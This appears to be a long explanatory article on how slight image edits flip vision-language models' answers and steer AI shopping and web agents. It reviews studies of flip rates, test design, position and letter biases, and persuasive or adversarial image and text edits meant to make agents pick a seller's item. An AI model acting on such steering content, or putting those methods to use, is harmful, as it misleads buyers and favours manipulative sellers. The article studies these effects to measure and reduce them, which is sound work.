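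The near-perfect balance is partly an artefact of the overlays. They never named the model's original choice, so they could name the correct option only when that choice was wrong, which favoured corrections. Excluding the overlays, 2,136 answers change from right to wrong and 1,809 from wrong to right, and accuracy falls by 0.45 points. Most of these changes still cancel out, with about 12 changes between right and wrong for each correct answer lost overall.

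These counts leave out flips from one wrong answer to another. For sideways shifts, the flip rate of 6.2% comes to about 1,730 flips, but only the 1,312 counted earlier switched between right and wrong. The other 420 or so, about a quarter, did not affect accuracy.

As edits get stronger, newly wrong and newly right answers offset each other less in the accuracy score. Saxena and colleagues found that high-severity edits on MMBench changed 6.33% of answers from right to wrong and 1.78% from wrong to right. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to flips for severe edits than for mild ones.

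### Movement behind an unchanged answer

A model can keep the same answer while its margin over other answers shrinks, so Wani and colleagues also compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each position in its text. At the last position before the answer to an open question, the hidden states for shifted and original pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.989. The similarity was 0.866 for pictures with instructions written on them, although about four fifths of those instructions did not change the model's choice.

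In another comparison, which used answers the model wrote freely, instructions moved the hidden states by 78% of the average distance between unrelated pictures, while shifts moved them by 4% of that distance. The 78% doesn't necessarily reflect a change in meaning, because rewording an answer changes these hidden states even if its meaning stays the same. The effect was also smaller in Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family, where the equivalent figure was 18%.

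Any edit moves a model's hidden states somewhat, since different pixels produce different numbers. Whether the answer flips depends on whether that movement favours a rival option. Jung and colleagues found that edits which flipped an answer moved hidden states by an average of 15.2 units and edits which did not flip it by 15.6, but in different directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found larger movements when answers flipped, but their edits varied more, from a four-pixel shift to a 30-degree rotation, so some moved the hidden states much further than others.

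### Larger models are not reliably steadier

One might expect better models to flip less. Wani and colleagues tested three families at different sizes, where the number in each name gives the model's size in billions of weights:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Image vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
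| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

In each family, the smallest model was the least accurate and the least vulnerable. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a vulnerability of 54.7%, but it scored only 44.1% with this method of reading answers, and Wani and colleagues do not rely on its results.

These totals include text overlays, and a model that reads better may also follow written instructions more readily. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's vulnerability to sideways shifts alone rose from 22.9% to 35.5%. A very weak model may also be stable only because it favours one answer letter regardless of the picture, and LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B scores not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four options.

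Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *V²R-Bench* that consistency scores can mislead when read without accuracy. They tested 21 VLMs on objects they had moved, turned and resized. Phi-3-Vision recognised 1.8% of the turned objects but scored 100% for consistency. The score is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's performance across the versions, so a model that fails on every version scores 100%, even if it gives a different wrong answer each time.

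On NaturalBench, however, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model was more accurate than the smaller one and less vulnerable (36% against 52%). Size alone evidently doesn't fix the problem, but the results don't show that larger models are generally more vulnerable.

### Exposure changes and written reasoning

The tests so far used short answers. VISFLIP, a benchmark that Jung and colleagues built mainly to test a way of reducing flips, covers models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To compare four models, the researchers applied the slight exposure changes described earlier to physics pictures:

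| Model | Accuracy on originals | Reported flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The appendix lists 15 random exposure changes per question and 41 flips for GPT-5.5. That is 9.6% of about 427 questions, and there were far more edited pictures than questions. A question therefore seems to count as flipped if any of its 15 versions changes the answer, so the figures measure the share of images vulnerable to at least one edit. For GPT-5.5, the share of edited pictures that flipped could be anywhere from 0.64%, if every flipped question flipped once, to 9.6%, if every one flipped all 15 times. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the range is 3.2% to 47.6%.

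The true values are probably well below the upper limits. In a separate search, Jung and colleagues edited each picture until they had one version that flipped the answer and one that did not. On the physics questions, successful searches for Qwen took 8.7 edited pictures on average. A typical fragile question therefore flips under only a minority of edits, unless the versions that left the answer unchanged were the hard ones to find.

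Chance may also have contributed to the figures for the two commercial models. The researchers used reproducible settings for the models they ran themselves, but describe no repeated runs of the unedited pictures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. If a repeated request changed GPT-5.5's answer 0.67% of the time, independently on each of the 15 tries per question, 9.6% of questions would appear to flip even if the edits had no effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, a rate of 1.6% would be enough to produce the reported figure. Real randomness would mostly affect a few difficult questions and so produce fewer apparent flips, but only repeated runs could show how many.

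GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B changed their answers on many of the same questions. Of GPT-5.5's 41 flips, 31 were on questions where Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This overlap doesn't rule out random variation, because a model is also more likely to change its answer to a hard question when asked it again.

In VISFLIP's main test sets, the flip rate depended more on the kind of question than on the kind of edit. For Qwen3-VL-8B, changes in exposure, white balance and JPEG compression each flipped 43% to 44% of answers to the physics questions. On pictures of robots at work, exposure changes, lens smudges and motion blur flipped 15% to 19% of answers. On medical pictures, the edits, which included rotations of up to four degrees, flipped 44% to 58%.

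Brightness changes can have almost no effect in other tests. Wani and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B on 100 pictures from GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Changes in brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8% of answers, while blur flipped up to 8.0% and JPEG compression up to 7.4%. The 47.6% figure is higher partly because it counts a flip if any of 15 versions changes the answer, and probably more because the questions were harder. The written reasoning may also widen the gap, but no experiment has isolated that effect by asking one model the same questions with and without reasoning.

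### From one changed word to another answer

Once an image edit changes one word of a model's written reasoning, the two runs differ in text as well as image, and the difference in text can affect the answer more. The final answer may then follow reasonably from a sentence that appears in only one of the runs.

Jung and colleagues give an example with Gemma-3-12B. The question says that a robot is moving away from a can with its gripper open and asks what the robot will do next. On the original image, the model correctly answered that the robot would approach the can. On a slightly darker version, it wrote that the robot had already released the can, so the next logical action would be to move away. That answer follows from the model's statement that the can had been released, but the question had already said the robot was moving away.

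To find where such runs diverge, the researchers gave the model the same text with the original and the edited image and checked whether its most probable next token changed. After a disagreement, they continued both runs with the same token, so each disagreement came from the image alone and not from earlier differences in wording.

Most disagreements occurred at near-ties, where the two leading tokens were less than 0.3 apart in probability. About one in seven tokens was a near-tie, so a 200-token answer would contain about 28. The edit changed the leading token at about 20% of near-ties, compared with 0.25% of other positions. Many near-ties are presumably choices between equivalent wordings, where a change does no harm.

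These figures come only from answers that flipped. Answers that stayed the same may contain just as many near-ties and changed words, so the analysis shows where the wording diverges but not which of those differences change the answer.

This account can be consistent with the butterfly example, in which Rosenfeld and colleagues saw the probability of the answer swing widely as they shifted the photograph. The account concerns the gap between two candidate words at a single point in a text, while the butterfly example concerns the change in the probability of the final answer from one picture to the next. In a long answer, a near-tie between two words early on can change the reasoning that follows, so that the model ends up almost certain of a different answer.

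That explanation doesn't cover the butterfly photograph, because the model answered with one word and had written no earlier text that could have contained a mistake. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 10%, the gap between the scores of "yes" and "no" moves by 4.4, far more than it takes to flip a nearly tied answer. Some flips must therefore come from large changes in how the network processes the picture.

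Such large swings are probably not typical of short answers. They come from a single illustrated example, and nobody has reported what share of flips looks like it. Across the NaturalBench pictures, stability under edits correlated with the model's confidence (0.76), so answers were much more likely to flip on pictures where confidence was low. For long answers, confidence on the original image barely predicted flips in VISFLIP, as one would expect if flips depend on near-ties scattered through the text.

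### Consistency on easy questions

Newer models still have trouble giving consistently right answers about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, and some of the questions use only text.

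The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the related questions in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Most of the drop to 85.8% comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). That is close to 85.8%, so the result shows little weakness on related questions beyond the occasional errors already counted in the single-try score. The stricter score is still useful in practice, because someone who automates a task needs every answer to be right.

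*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. The right answer can differ within a family, and the pictures are not slightly edited copies of one another, so the result is not a flip rate. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be on easy questions chosen at random.

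### How to run a sound test

A test of mild edits should begin by submitting the unedited picture several times. The share of answers that change is the noise floor, and only flips above that rate are evidence that the edit had an effect. This step is still needed when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that exact repeats at that setting produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model.

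Responses with different wording often give the same answer, so the noise floor can be much lower for answers than for wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that, with greedy decoding, repeated answers to text questions differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Answers can also change much more often. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times at temperature zero on 43 video clips. The model's label changed on 16% to 37% of the clips, depending on the instructions.

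The noise floor has to be calculated in the same way as the measure it is compared with. If a picture counts as vulnerable when any of 15 edits flips the model's answer, the fair comparison is the share of pictures for which any of 15 unedited repeats gives a different answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* makes a similar comparison for reworded questions. On one benchmark, two samples from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. Rewording therefore had an effect, but more than a third of the disagreement would have occurred without it.

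The tester should also fix the edits, their strength and their number before seeing any answers. If the tester keeps trying new exposure levels until the answer changes, the result depends more on how long they searched than on how the model handles everyday pictures. VISFLIP's search for flipped and unflipped pairs was a sensible way to collect examples, but its success rate also depends on the rule for when to stop. The question and the order of the options should stay the same throughout, since reversing the order can change an answer by itself.

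The report should give the flip rate and image vulnerability for each type of edit, along with the number of edited versions. Text overlays should have their own line, and so should edits that could change the right answer, such as a rotation when the question is about which way something faces. The report should also count broken answers, corrected answers and changes between wrong answers separately, because accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers changed.

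Confidence intervals should be calculated with the picture, not the edited version, as the independent unit. Suppose a test makes 27 edits to each of 560 pictures and finds a flip rate of 7% and an image vulnerability of 36%. Treating the 15,120 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.4 percentage points around the flip rate. But 64% of the pictures have no flips and the rest average about five each, so the correct interval is at least ±0.8 points.

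A simple way to get the wider interval is to draw 560 pictures at random with replacement, keep all 27 answers for each one drawn, recompute the flip rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Measured or Real?* (2026) used this method on text models, resampling whole questions 2,000 times. Image vulnerability has only one value per picture, so an ordinary interval for a percentage is enough. For GPT-5.5's 41 flips in about 427 questions, that interval is 7% to 13%, which doesn't account for the missing noise floor.

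## Choosing among several images

Unlike a model that names the object in a single photograph, a shopping agent compares the products on a page of photographs and picks one. A product can therefore lose because someone edited a competing product's photograph, even if its own stayed the same. There is also often no clearly right or wrong pick, because several products fit the request.

### A small gap between two options

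A standard way to describe such choices is to give each option a utility, a number for how attractive it is to whoever is choosing. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, apply this idea to VLMs that compare two images. If the options have utilities $U_A$ and $U_B$, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(U_A - U_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

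This is the softmax rule for two options, and the gap between the utilities is the decision margin. A gap of zero gives 50%.

Suppose a VLM compares photographs of two similar desk lamps, and a slight change in exposure makes lamp A a little less attractive:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Gap | Chance of A | Most probable pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 55% | A |
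| A's photograph edited | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 45% | B |

The probability of choosing A has fallen by only ten percentage points. But a system that always takes the most probable option now picks B every time, so if 10,000 buyers make the same request, all 10,000 sales move to B's seller. If the system sampled its answers instead, only about 1,000 sales would move.

The choice among search results tends to be close, because the search has already removed the items that don't fit. With more options, an item can be the most probable pick with an even smaller probability. If eight items tie, each has a 12.5% chance of being picked. Raising the utility of one by 0.4 makes it the most probable pick, but its chance is still only 17.6%.

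Flips in close contests are also hard to measure when a model samples its answers. If the model picks lamp A 55% of the time before the edit and 45% afterwards, an answer from before and an answer from after will differ 50.5% of the time. But two answers about the unedited pair differ 49.5% of the time, so the edit adds only one percentage point. The tester has to compare how often the model picks A in each version, and needs about 390 answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point change.

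We can't score the model's choice for accuracy because the question has no right answer. When a model switches from one lamp to another, whether the change is an improvement or a mistake depends on what the buyer wanted.

### Three causes of a changed pick

The edit may have changed how the model identifies an item, as when deployed models misidentified a cheap watch as a Rolex and recommended it. The model may instead identify the item correctly but favour its new presentation, such as warmer light or a brighter background. Or the choice may depend on the item's position or letter label, in which case rearranging the page can change the choice even if the photographs stay the same.

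A different test reveals each cause. A tester can ask the model to identify every item before and after the edit. If its answers stay the same, the tester can show two copies of one product presented differently, then swap the presentations. To find a position effect, the tester can reverse the order of the pictures without changing them.

Order reversal works because it flips the sign of the position effect. Suppose lamp A's utility exceeds lamp B's by $d$, and first place adds $b$ to the utility of whichever lamp has it. Lamp A then leads by $d + b$ when it comes first and by $d - b$ when it comes second. The average of the two leads is $d$, and half their difference is $b$. If $d$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, lamp A leads by 0.7 in first place and trails by 0.3 in second, so the model picks whichever lamp comes first. If $b$ were only 0.1, the model would pick lamp A both times.

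Cherep and colleagues ask about every pair in both orders and exclude the pair if the answers disagree. This protects their results from position effects, but it also removes many of the pairs between which the model has only a slight preference, and those choices are the most likely to flip. Excluding pairs can also exaggerate preferences, because the models they tested sample their answers. A model that picks A 70% of the time, independently in each order, picks A twice for 49% of pairs and B twice for 9%. Among the remaining pairs, it picks A 84% of the time.

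### Letters and shelf positions

Twelve products can be arranged on a shelf in about 479 million ways, so a tester can't try them all. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) separated the causes of a model's choice with only 12 arrangements per product category, in which every product stood in every place exactly once. They drew shelves with each product labelled with a letter from A to L, and asked VLMs which product they would put in the basket. The letters ran in reading order on some shelves, in reverse order on others and at random on the rest.

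They then fitted a model in which the probability of choosing option $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_{\text{letter}(j)} + \gamma_{\text{place}(j)} + \delta_{\text{product}(j)})}{\sum_{k} \exp(\alpha_{\text{letter}(k)} + \gamma_{\text{place}(k)} + \delta_{\text{product}(k)})}.$$

The three terms are the effects of the letter, the place and the product itself. Every product appears in every place, so a preference for the top of the shelf can't be mistaken for a preference for the product there. Varying the letter order separates the effect of the letter from that of the place in the same way.

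These are the results for three commercial models, with the first two effects given as the factor by which they multiply the odds of a choice:

| Chooser | Letter A, compared with an average letter | Top shelf, compared with the bottom | Found the one product that met a stated need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.3 | 1.9 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.8 | 2.0 | 90% |
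| People in earlier studies | – | 1.1 | – |

If 12 products were equally attractive, each would get 8% of the choices without letters. If letters were added and only the letter A had any effect, a factor of 2.3 would raise product A's share to 17%, and a factor of 8.8 would raise it to 44%. The top-shelf figure for GPT-6 Luna is uncertain because its interval runs from almost no effect to a factor of 4.7.

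The letter effect seems specific to the letter A, since the first letter gained much less when the labels ran from M to X. The shelf effect depends mostly on position in the picture. When Kim and colleagues turned the image upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the picture.

A clear request outweighed both effects. The right-hand column covers shelves where only one product met the request, such as a request for something to check for a fever. The models chose that product on nearly every shelf for which they gave an answer. Letters and places therefore matter most when several products fit the request.

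Letter labels may also matter more when the picture contains less information. On shelves of identical blank packs, labelling a pack A multiplied the odds that Qwen3.8-Flash would pick it by 13, compared with 2.3 on ordinary product photos. Blank packs are an extreme case, but they suggest that an edit that hides the differences between products could push picks towards A without favouring any product.

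A yellow frame around one product multiplied its share of choices by 4.4 to 5.8, although the frame reveals nothing about the product. Changing the camera angle left the preferences among products almost the same when averaged over many shelves and corrected for noise, but individual answers can still flip.

The letter and place effects were similar in every category, so Kim and colleagues could estimate them on some pictures and subtract them from the answers on others. On photographs of real shelves, the correction reduced the first letter's share of Qwen3.8-Flash's choices from 37.3% to 10.0%, close to the 9.0% it would get if choices were spread evenly. The correction also improved the other two models' rankings of the products, though the rankings were still rough. With 12 answers per shelf, the rank correlation with a reference ranking rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and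 to 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna.

### Edits that make a picture more attractive

*Visual Persuasion* measures the second cause, presentation. Cherep and colleagues used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, booking a hotel and shortlisting a job candidate. An image-editing model first made each picture more appealing in a single step. Three automated methods then refined the edits over many rounds. Nine VLMs compared the original, single-step and refined versions in pairs.

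The simple edits alone raised the probability of selection by roughly 0.2 to 0.4. These are the results for four of the nine models and for people, using the refinement method that Cherep and colleagues developed themselves:

| Chooser | Original | Simple edit | Refined edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 57% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 54% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 53% | 71% |
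| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 22% | 57% | 73% |
| People | 29% | 59% | 66% |

Each figure is the share of contests a version won against the other two versions of the same picture. If the edits had no effect, every figure would be 50%.

People's choices shifted in the same direction as the models' and by about as much. The human studies had 154 participants, but only 64 compared unprocessed originals with edits. Another 50 compared the refined edits with one another, and 40 tested a remedy.

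These edits are much larger than a two-pixel shift and are easy to see. The editing model had instructions to "avoid small superficial adjustments". It moved products from plain backgrounds into furnished rooms and replaced job candidates' casual clothes with business suits. It added marble tables and indoor trees to hotels, and patios, fire pits and swimming pools to houses.

Some of the edits are also relevant to the choice. A buyer may reasonably pay more for a house with a pool than for the same house without one. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some changes may add real value and so make a different choice rational. They checked that people could still match the originals with their edited versions, and both raters got only 11 of 400 pairs wrong. But a house can be easy to recognise after a pool is added, so this check doesn't establish that the two pictures offer the same thing.

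The study therefore shows that VLMs respond strongly to the combination of presentation and added amenities. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from lighting or background alone, and excluding inconsistent pairs may have inflated the models' figures.

Cherep and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, in which a model edits both pictures before the comparison to even out features that don't matter for the task. Three rounds of this made the VLMs' choices more even than one round did, but the models still chose the refined edits more often. Their choices also changed more often when the order of the pictures changed, as expected when comparisons are closer. When people chose, the original beat the refined edit in 26% of comparisons before this treatment and 45% after three rounds, averaged over the four tasks.

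The treatment works partly by making the original pictures look more like the edited ones. The agent then compares two pictures that neither seller supplied, and the treatment could remove a real difference between the items along with the irrelevant ones.

### When a VLM acts as the judge

Developers also use VLMs to judge which of two pictures is better. Two of the three refinement methods in *Visual Persuasion* used such comparisons, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The third revised its edits in response to written criticism instead.

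When Gemini 3 Flash compared the finished pictures from all three methods, it chose the third method's pictures in only 14% of their comparisons. The other eight VLMs chose them in 13% to 31%, and people chose them in 51%. People's preferences among the three methods were too weak to distinguish from chance. Even if setting aside inconsistent pairs exaggerated Gemini's preference as much as in the 70% example, its underlying figure would be about 29%, still far below the figure for people.

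Models and people agreed that the edited pictures were more attractive than the originals, but disagreed about which edited pictures were best. A developer who lets one VLM select pictures may get ones that other VLMs like but that people find no better than the rejected ones.

### Less visible changes

Adversarial noise is much harder to see than an added object such as a swimming pool. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, studied a seller who can change only their own listing on a page of eight items. They altered the listing's picture by at most 8 levels per pixel value, rewrote its text, or did both, but only the picture results concern choices flipped by changes to an image.

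With noise alone, GPT-4.1's rate of picking the altered item rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen-2.5-VL's rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. In the choice model, these increases correspond to utility gains of about 0.5 and 1.6. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 170 trials. If that is the sample size, GPT-4.1's increase from 20 to 32 picks could still be due to chance, but Qwen-2.5-VL's increase from 11 to 43 is far too large to be explained that way.

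Rewriting the text had a much larger effect. It led GPT-4.1 to pick the item in 59% of trials with films and 67% with shop products, compared with 12.5% for random picking. Adding image noise to the rewritten text raised the share by only 3.5 percentage points on average across four models and both tasks, and with 100 trials per setting, the individual differences could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues present the combination as significantly more powerful than either change alone, but the image noise evidently contributed little to their highest figures.

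Noise changed the models' descriptions of images more easily than their choices among them. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues tried to make models describe one object as another, such as an apple as an orange. This worked 62.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 70.0% with Qwen-2.5-VL. This test used different pictures from the selection test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, changing how a model perceives an item only gets it chosen if the false quality decides the choice, and the item is competing with seven others.

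A VLM also had difficulty detecting the noise. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that someone had manipulated one of the eight items and asked which one. It picked the item with the altered picture 20.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from random guessing.

*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) reports a much higher figure, a 100% success rate on three VLMs that chose among four pictures. It counted an altered picture as a success if a model chose it in more than 25% of 100 trials, with the four pictures in a new random order each time. A picture chosen in only 26 trials would count as a success, so the 100% rate does not mean that the models always chose the altered picture.

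The 100% figure is the share of altered pictures that passed this test, not the share of choices they won. A picture as attractive as its three rivals would pass by luck about 45% of the time. Kang and colleagues also allowed up to 20 rounds of changes per picture and stopped once the picture reached the threshold. If the trials that ended the search also served as the final test, an average picture would almost always pass eventually. But they report that success remained high at stricter thresholds, so many of the pictures probably did considerably better than average.

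Kang and colleagues deliberately generated unattractive starting pictures and confirmed that the models rarely chose them, so some of the later gain may come from fixing pictures that were made to look bad. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, then produced a new version of each picture, guided by descriptions such as "premium quality". Kang and colleagues call the changes imperceptible to people but report no test with human viewers. The method is closer to the visible makeovers in *Visual Persuasion* than to changing each pixel by a few levels.

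### Web pages and buttons

On a real web page, the agent sees a picture together with its title, price and surroundings. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, restyled one item on saved pages from five websites without changing its text. They tested 48 variants on four agents, with 50 trials each. A contrasting background raised the share of clicks on the item by 11.7 percentage points on average, and a larger card attracted more clicks. Position also mattered. On a hotel page, one agent clicked a hotel in 18% of trials when it was listed first and in none when it was in the middle of the list.

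Blurring only the item's picture usually had little effect, while blurring the whole card reduced clicks considerably. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents rely heavily on the text. Qwen3-VL-8B was an exception, since a one-pixel blur of the picture lowered its clicks on the item from 32% to 6%, averaged over the websites. The strongest blurs reduced clicks less, so lost detail can't be the whole explanation. Smaller lettering also cut the clicks, to 9%, which suggests that the item's lead on the original page was easily lost.

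Buttons differ from products in that the instruction usually identifies one correct target. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested three related models, each with 7 billion weights, on 390 clicking tasks. They restyled the pages, which included shuffling some buttons, or zoomed out to 70%:

| Change to the page | Outcomes that flipped | Hit became miss | Miss became hit |
|---|---|---|---|
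| New style | 14.9% | 378 | 320 |
| 70% zoom | 15.5% | 485 | 241 |

Restyling changed many outcomes but had little net effect on accuracy. Zooming changed a similar share of outcomes and lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of instruction. The table leaves out clicks that moved from one wrong button to another.

Restyling flipped about 9% to 11% of outcomes when the instruction named the target directly, and about 19% to 22% when it described the target by its position, such as the button above "Email". The models were also much less accurate on instructions that used position. An agent is easier to divert when it has trouble identifying the button the user means.

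### When a changed pick is a fault

Say two equally reliable sellers list the same lamp, one with a photo taken in warm light and the other in cool light. If both charge $20, a flip caused by the lighting doesn't harm the buyer, who gets the same lamp at the same price either way. If the warmly lit lamp costs $25 instead, a model that has identified the lamps as the same should pick the cheaper one regardless of the lighting. Flipping to the $25 listing is then an error, even if the model usually picks warmly lit photos.

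Kim and colleagues ran a similar test in which the two options differed only in price. They placed the same product twice on a shelf, side by side, at 0.8 and 1.25 times its list price, and told Qwen3.8-Flash to act as a shopper on a tight budget. When it chose one of the two copies, it took the cheaper one only 58.7% of the time and otherwise paid 56% more for the same product. The model could read the prices, since in another test it had correctly found the product with a given price on every shelf. Kim and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model responds to price, which is fair, but a careful shopper on a tight budget would take the cheaper copy every time. For a model this unreliable about an obvious advantage, better lighting may also outweigh a lower price.

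If the lamps differ but suit the buyer equally well and cost the same, either pick is acceptable. A model that chose by coin toss would change its answer half the time without making a mistake. Penalising every flip would favour a model that always picks option A, which is consistent but useless for judging lamps.

A fault can still emerge over many purchases. If the model breaks every tie in favor of the warmer light, the seller with the warmer photograph gets all the sales, although buyers have no reason to prefer that lamp. The tester can check for this by swapping the two lamps' lighting, letters and positions and counting the picks. Each lamp should win about half the time in every version, unless the model favors a particular light, letter or position.

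Many real choices are harder to classify because presentation can be part of what the buyer wants. Someone who asks for a cheerful hotel room has reason to care about the light in the photograph, provided the room looks like that. A model that switches to a house because its picture now includes a pool has also responded sensibly to what it was shown. If the pool doesn't exist, the picture misled the buyer, but the model's response to it was still sensible.

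## Why decisions lie so close to a flip

Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still don't agree on why an invisible change can flip an ordinary classifier's choice on almost any photograph. In their view, a good theory should also explain why these changes look like noise, why they transfer between separately trained models, and why training a network to resist them is difficult and makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

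### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a network responds almost linearly to small changes, and that an image has enough pixel values for tiny harmful changes to add up. The best evidence for this linear account is the success of the one-step search.

Salvatore and colleagues object that searches with many steps work better than those with fewer, which suggests that nonlinearity matters. However, a search can work with only a rough estimate of the slope.

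More importantly, the theory doesn't explain why training produces such vulnerable weights. Having many pixels doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile. If someone replaces every pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels and gives each copy a quarter of the original weight, the image has four times as many pixels, but the classifier makes the same choices. The absolute values of the weights also have the same sum, so a flip still requires the same change per pixel. Extra pixels make the classifier more fragile only if they have weights of their own that don't average out.

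### Predictive patterns that people don't use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that a network's choice flips because the network relies on real information that is easy to change. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the right label, even on new photographs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people notice it. A small perturbation can erase a faint pattern or replace it with the pattern of another class.

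In their best-known experiment, they trained a new network on pictures whose labels look wrong to a person. They first perturbed each picture until another network gave it a chosen wrong label, then used that label for training. For example, a picture of a dog, altered so that the other network classified it as a cat, was labeled "cat". They then tested the new network on unaltered pictures.

Gorton and Lewis report that a new network trained on perturbed dog pictures labelled as cats classifies unaltered pictures correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain something that also occurs in real pictures of cats. This would also explain why perturbations made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn to use the same patterns.

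The experiment shows that perturbations carry useful information, but it doesn't explain why a small change has such a large effect. Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation may weakly activate many useful parts of the network, which would produce the same result. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add that a pattern's fragility depends on how the network represents it, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

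### Geometry in high dimensions

Other theories attribute the problem to the number of dimensions, which is the number of pixel values in an image. In a three-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, 94% of the volume is more than 0.01 from every face. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, that share is about $10^{-27}$, so almost every point is within 0.01 of a face. If the images a classifier assigns to a class form a region of this kind, almost all of them are close to a flip.

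Shafahi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, restate. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images. Let $P$ be the probability that an image from that class is either misclassified already or flips within a mean squared change of γ. Then

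$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $U$ is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ is 1. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and a typical change of one grey level per value, $P$ would then be at least 99.99%.

Real photographs are much more concentrated than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained all the pictures of a class. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class fitted into about $10^{-1067}$ of the space of possible images. $U$ is then at least $10^{1067}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The measurement is rough, because they needed up to 100 altered copies of each original to have enough pictures, but the theorem would be useful here only if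 the measurement were wrong by an enormous factor.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist if the classes occupy small, well-separated regions. People also recognise objects in the same pictures, and small changes don't flip their answers so easily, which suggests that having many pixels doesn't make fragility inevitable.

In practice, larger pictures are still easier to flip. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the pictures in three collections to four sizes, trained separate classifiers at each size, and searched for the smallest change that flipped each correctly classified picture. The table gives the change sufficient to flip 90% of these pictures for the most resistant classifier at each size, converted from mean squared error to a typical change in grey levels:

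| Pictures | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated images, labelled by generator | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated images. It would not have fallen for the classifier with duplicated pixels, so something other than the pixel count must contribute to the drop.

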